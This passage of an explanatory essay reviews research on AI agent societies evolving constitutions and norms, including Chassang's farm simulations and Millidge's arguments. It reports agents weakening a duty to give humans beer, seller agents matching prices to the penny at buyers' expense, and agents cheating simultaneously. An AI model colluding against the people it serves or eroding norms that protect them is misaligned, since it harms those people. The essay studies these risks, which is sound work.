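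The search kept three separate populations of ten constitutions. A language model studied how the agents had behaved and proposed changes, mostly to the constitutions that had scored best. Every five rounds, the top fifth of each population moved to its neighbours. After 30 rounds, the researchers compared the winner with three constitutions that hadn't evolved:

| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
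|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and protect yourself | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Rules written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved rules | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution had seven rules, in order of priority:

1. Deposit any resources your team needs immediately.
2. Keep your contributions high enough to avoid elimination.
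3. If you are carrying nothing, collect what the team needs.
4. Move toward whatever the team is shortest of.
5. Give surplus resources to nearby teammates.
6. Announce a find only if it includes at least two resources.
7. Don't be aggressive unless somebody attacks you.

Agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest spent 62% of their actions on social activity, mostly telling one another things. Under the evolved rules, that share fell to 1%. Kumar and colleagues explain that agents with the same precise rules can predict one another, such as where a teammate carrying wood will take it, so they have less to discuss.

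The result shows that a search can find better rules for this game than a vague list of virtues. It is weaker evidence that agents can evolve norms of their own, because a program outside the society chose which constitutions survived. No agent had to be persuaded to adopt a rule, and none gained anything by secretly breaking one. Several of the rules are also closer to tactics than to norms. "Deposit immediately" is good advice in this game but offers little guidance on how agents should treat one another elsewhere. The comparison with Claude is somewhat unfair because Claude had one attempt, and its prompt explained the game but didn't mention the score.

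### Norms that help humans at the agents' expense

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies a harder case, in which agents compete and the norm benefits only humans. Agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, and a barley farm has to trade with a hops farm to make beer. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in growing. Farms that invest more are more likely to win the land that becomes free each round, and a new farm inherits its parent's constitution. Before trading, the agents read each other's constitutions.

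A farm that gives beer away grows more slowly than a selfish one, so altruism dies out, just as the testing norm does without punishment. Farms can protect altruism by refusing to trade with selfish farms. But if nobody checks for these refusals, a farm can start trading with selfish farms without penalty. Once enough do, selfish farms grow faster again. Chassang's "norm enforcers" prevent this by also refusing partners that don't enforce the same rule. Chassang proves that a large population of norm enforcers will drive out any small group of newcomers of another type.

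Larger setbacks are more dangerous for norm enforcers. Suppose enforcers give away half of their beer and trade only with one another, while selfish farms give away none and can trade only among themselves. If the selfish share is u, selfish farms grow in proportion to u and enforcers in proportion to 0.5 × (1 − u), so enforcers grow faster only while u is below one-third. In a group of ten farms, one selfish farm among nine enforcers has a 2.6% chance of eventually taking over, while one enforcer among nine selfish farms has a 0.005% chance. If farms rarely change type and are equally likely to change in either direction, the group will consist entirely of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time.

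Chassang's solution is the "pragmatic" norm enforcer, a farm that gives beer away and refuses selfish partners only when pragmatic farms are a large majority. When they are a minority, it behaves selfishly, so it survives and can restore the norm later. Under suitable conditions, if a population can contain only pragmatic and selfish farms, all of them are pragmatic at least half of the time.

To test these predictions, Chassang ran simulations with 100 farms whose decisions came from the language model GPT-6 Luna. Each simulation lasted 100 rounds, and 40 farms changed hands in every round. The agents revised their constitutions as they went along, and each farm had a 25% chance per round of having to replace one principle with a new one based only on its latest results. The table gives averages over ten runs:

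| Starting constitution | Successful trades | Beer produced | Beer given to humans | Share given to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 99% | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Altruist that refuses selfish partners | 92% | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Norm enforcer | 76% | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 77% | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than the simpler enforcers did, but they turned down so many trades that humans received hardly any more beer. Pragmatic enforcers did best. Every constitution instructed farms with a partner that shared to give humans at least half of their beer, but the farms didn't keep this up under any of them. With the first three constitutions, the share had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. The pragmatic farms gave a larger share throughout, but it was falling too.

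The agents rarely rejected the humans outright. Instead, they made the duty to share conditional, merged it with goals about growth, or replaced it with notes about which seeds grew best. There are many more ways to weaken a norm than to restore it exactly, so random changes are more likely to harm it than to help it.

Chassang also points out that when people cooperate, their group gets richer, so competition between groups can favour its norms. But giving beer to humans makes a group of farms poorer, which makes the problem worse because competition between groups also works against the norm.

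These simulations probably exaggerate how fast norms decay, because Chassang set high rates of replacement and revision to save money. But they are optimistic in another way, since agents could read one another's real constitutions, while a deployed agent could publish good principles and follow others. Today's agents also don't usually reproduce by acquiring land, as the simulated agents did. Chassang thinks ideas are more likely to spread than whole agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, one agent passed its successor both its discoveries and its mistaken belief about how the task would be scored.

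### When competition favours recognisable values

Anthropic argues that people refined norms, reputations and ways to seek redress over many thousands of years. Language models are trained on text about these practices, but not under the pressures that made people care about them. An agent in a market has no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to and no colleague who remembers it. Anthropic therefore recommends putting agents in environments with social pressures like those people evolved under, and redesigning institutions for agents that can copy and improve themselves.

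A simple game shows how such a pressure could work. Suppose two agents earn 3 points each when both cooperate and 1 point each when both cheat, and an agent that cheats a cooperative partner earns 5. If the victim never cooperates again, the cheater gains 2 points once and loses 2 points at every later meeting. Cheating therefore leaves an agent worse off if the agents expect more than one further meeting. But if the cheater can return under a new name, its victim won't recognise it, so the threat of retaliation won't deter cheating. Agents might learn to cooperate in an environment that gave them lasting identities, though they might stop when they moved to one that didn't. Anthropic has not yet tested its recommendation.

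The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that competition can produce values that people would recognise as their own. A common fear is that competition among many AI systems would wear away every value except the urge to expand. Millidge replies that fierce competition also produced human beings. Affection helps partners support each other, curiosity helps them explore, and anger makes them punish cheats. Ideals such as honour and justice are ways for societies to pass on what they have learned about cooperation. Millidge expects similar values to evolve among AI systems under certain conditions:

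- The agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain more by working together than by fighting.
- They need to guard against cheating and deception, and are able to.
- They remember one another and have reputations.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- They can't calculate the best move in every situation.

The last condition is there because a rule such as "don't steal" is a shortcut that saves people from working out, each time, whether they would get away with stealing. An agent that could always work this out might still cooperate most of the time, but it would do so by calculation and would not need the rule.

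Millidge isn't sure that AI systems will meet these conditions. One system may become far more powerful than the rest, or systems may merge until it no longer makes sense to count them separately. Two systems that each pursue only one goal have little to trade. But AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because they could inspect one another's internal workings and would forget less.

The argument gives a good reason to expect agents to cooperate with one another, but a weaker one to expect them to look after people. Agents gain from being fair to those who can help or hurt them, and in Chassang's model humans can do neither. Anthropic's experiments with sellers are a small example of what may happen then. Even without a private channel, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny, which kept relations among the sellers stable at the buyers' expense.

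Human traditions have the same limitation. A practice that helps a community survive isn't necessarily moral, true or pleasant, an objection raised against Henrich in the University of Notre Dame essay. Millidge advises making as many AI systems as possible well aligned from the start, so that any badly aligned ones face a large coalition against them. The well-aligned systems don't need to have all their values in common, as long as the values they share are good for people. On this view, aligning individual agents still matters because it determines which values are available for selection.

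### Copies and speed

Selection can't improve a group whose members all behave alike, and even a thousand copies of a model may try only a handful of different norms. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could talk to one another played repeated rounds of a game like the one above. They all settled on the same strategy and then cheated at the same moment, which ruined everyone's score.

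Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. Developers can also add variety. Kumar and colleagues repeated their search with one population of constitutions instead of three. The best scores from each of three such runs were 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, compared with 0.530 and 0.577 from two runs with three populations. The lowest-scoring run got stuck on rules that made agents talk too much. Separate populations seem to help, though five runs are too few to be sure.

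Millidge adds that competition itself creates variety, because when a strategy becomes common, others can gain by specialising in beating it. Plankton compete fiercely in a largely uniform ocean, yet many species persist. This is a good reason to expect many strategies, but some will exploit agents that follow the norms. Variety also does little good if agents conform too strongly, because a better norm then never spreads beyond the agent that tried it.

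Rapid cultural change is a problem when the harm from a bad norm takes time to appear. Richerson and colleagues note that for most of history, institutions changed so slowly that individuals hardly noticed. That frustrated anyone with a good idea, but it gave a community time to discover that a new way of preparing manioc was making people ill. A group of agents that keeps whatever worked in the past hour would switch to boiling manioc, and it might make hundreds of further changes before the first symptoms appeared, which would make it hard to tell which change had caused them.

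Simulations can speed up the consequences too, which is an advantage over human history. But they include only the consequences somebody thought to model, and a simulation written by someone who thought cyanide was bitter but harmless would also favour boiling. Richerson and colleagues hope that evolutionary theory will help people change institutions fast enough to keep up with technology. For AI agents, a sensible compromise would be to try a new norm in a few teams and leave the others unchanged until even the slowest serious harm would have had time to appear.

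### Groups with incompatible norms

Such trials would leave different teams with different norms, but norms may also diverge without trials. According to Richerson and colleagues, human populations with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions. Suppose agents in one company repair any broken file they find, while agents in another always leave it to the file's owner. Either norm works when everybody follows it. If the companies start a joint project, the first group will look like intruders to the second, which will look negligent to the first. Each may punish the other for doing what it learned was right.

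One norm may eventually spread to all the agents, but it could be the worse one if it started with more followers. Suppose two agents each earn 5 points when both repair files immediately, 8 when both leave them to the owner, and nothing when their norms differ. If 70% of the agents come from the first company and follow its norm of repairing files, they earn 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points on average. The others earn 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the repair norm spreads.

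The groups could instead keep their own customs and share a few norms for dealing with outsiders, such as asking before changing another team's file. Leibo and colleagues describe human life this way. Either of two friends who take turns paying for dinner can change that habit, but one person acting alone can't change what is appropriate among strangers. An agent that has learned only from its own team's log will have seen few examples of how to treat strangers, so its developers would have to supply them.
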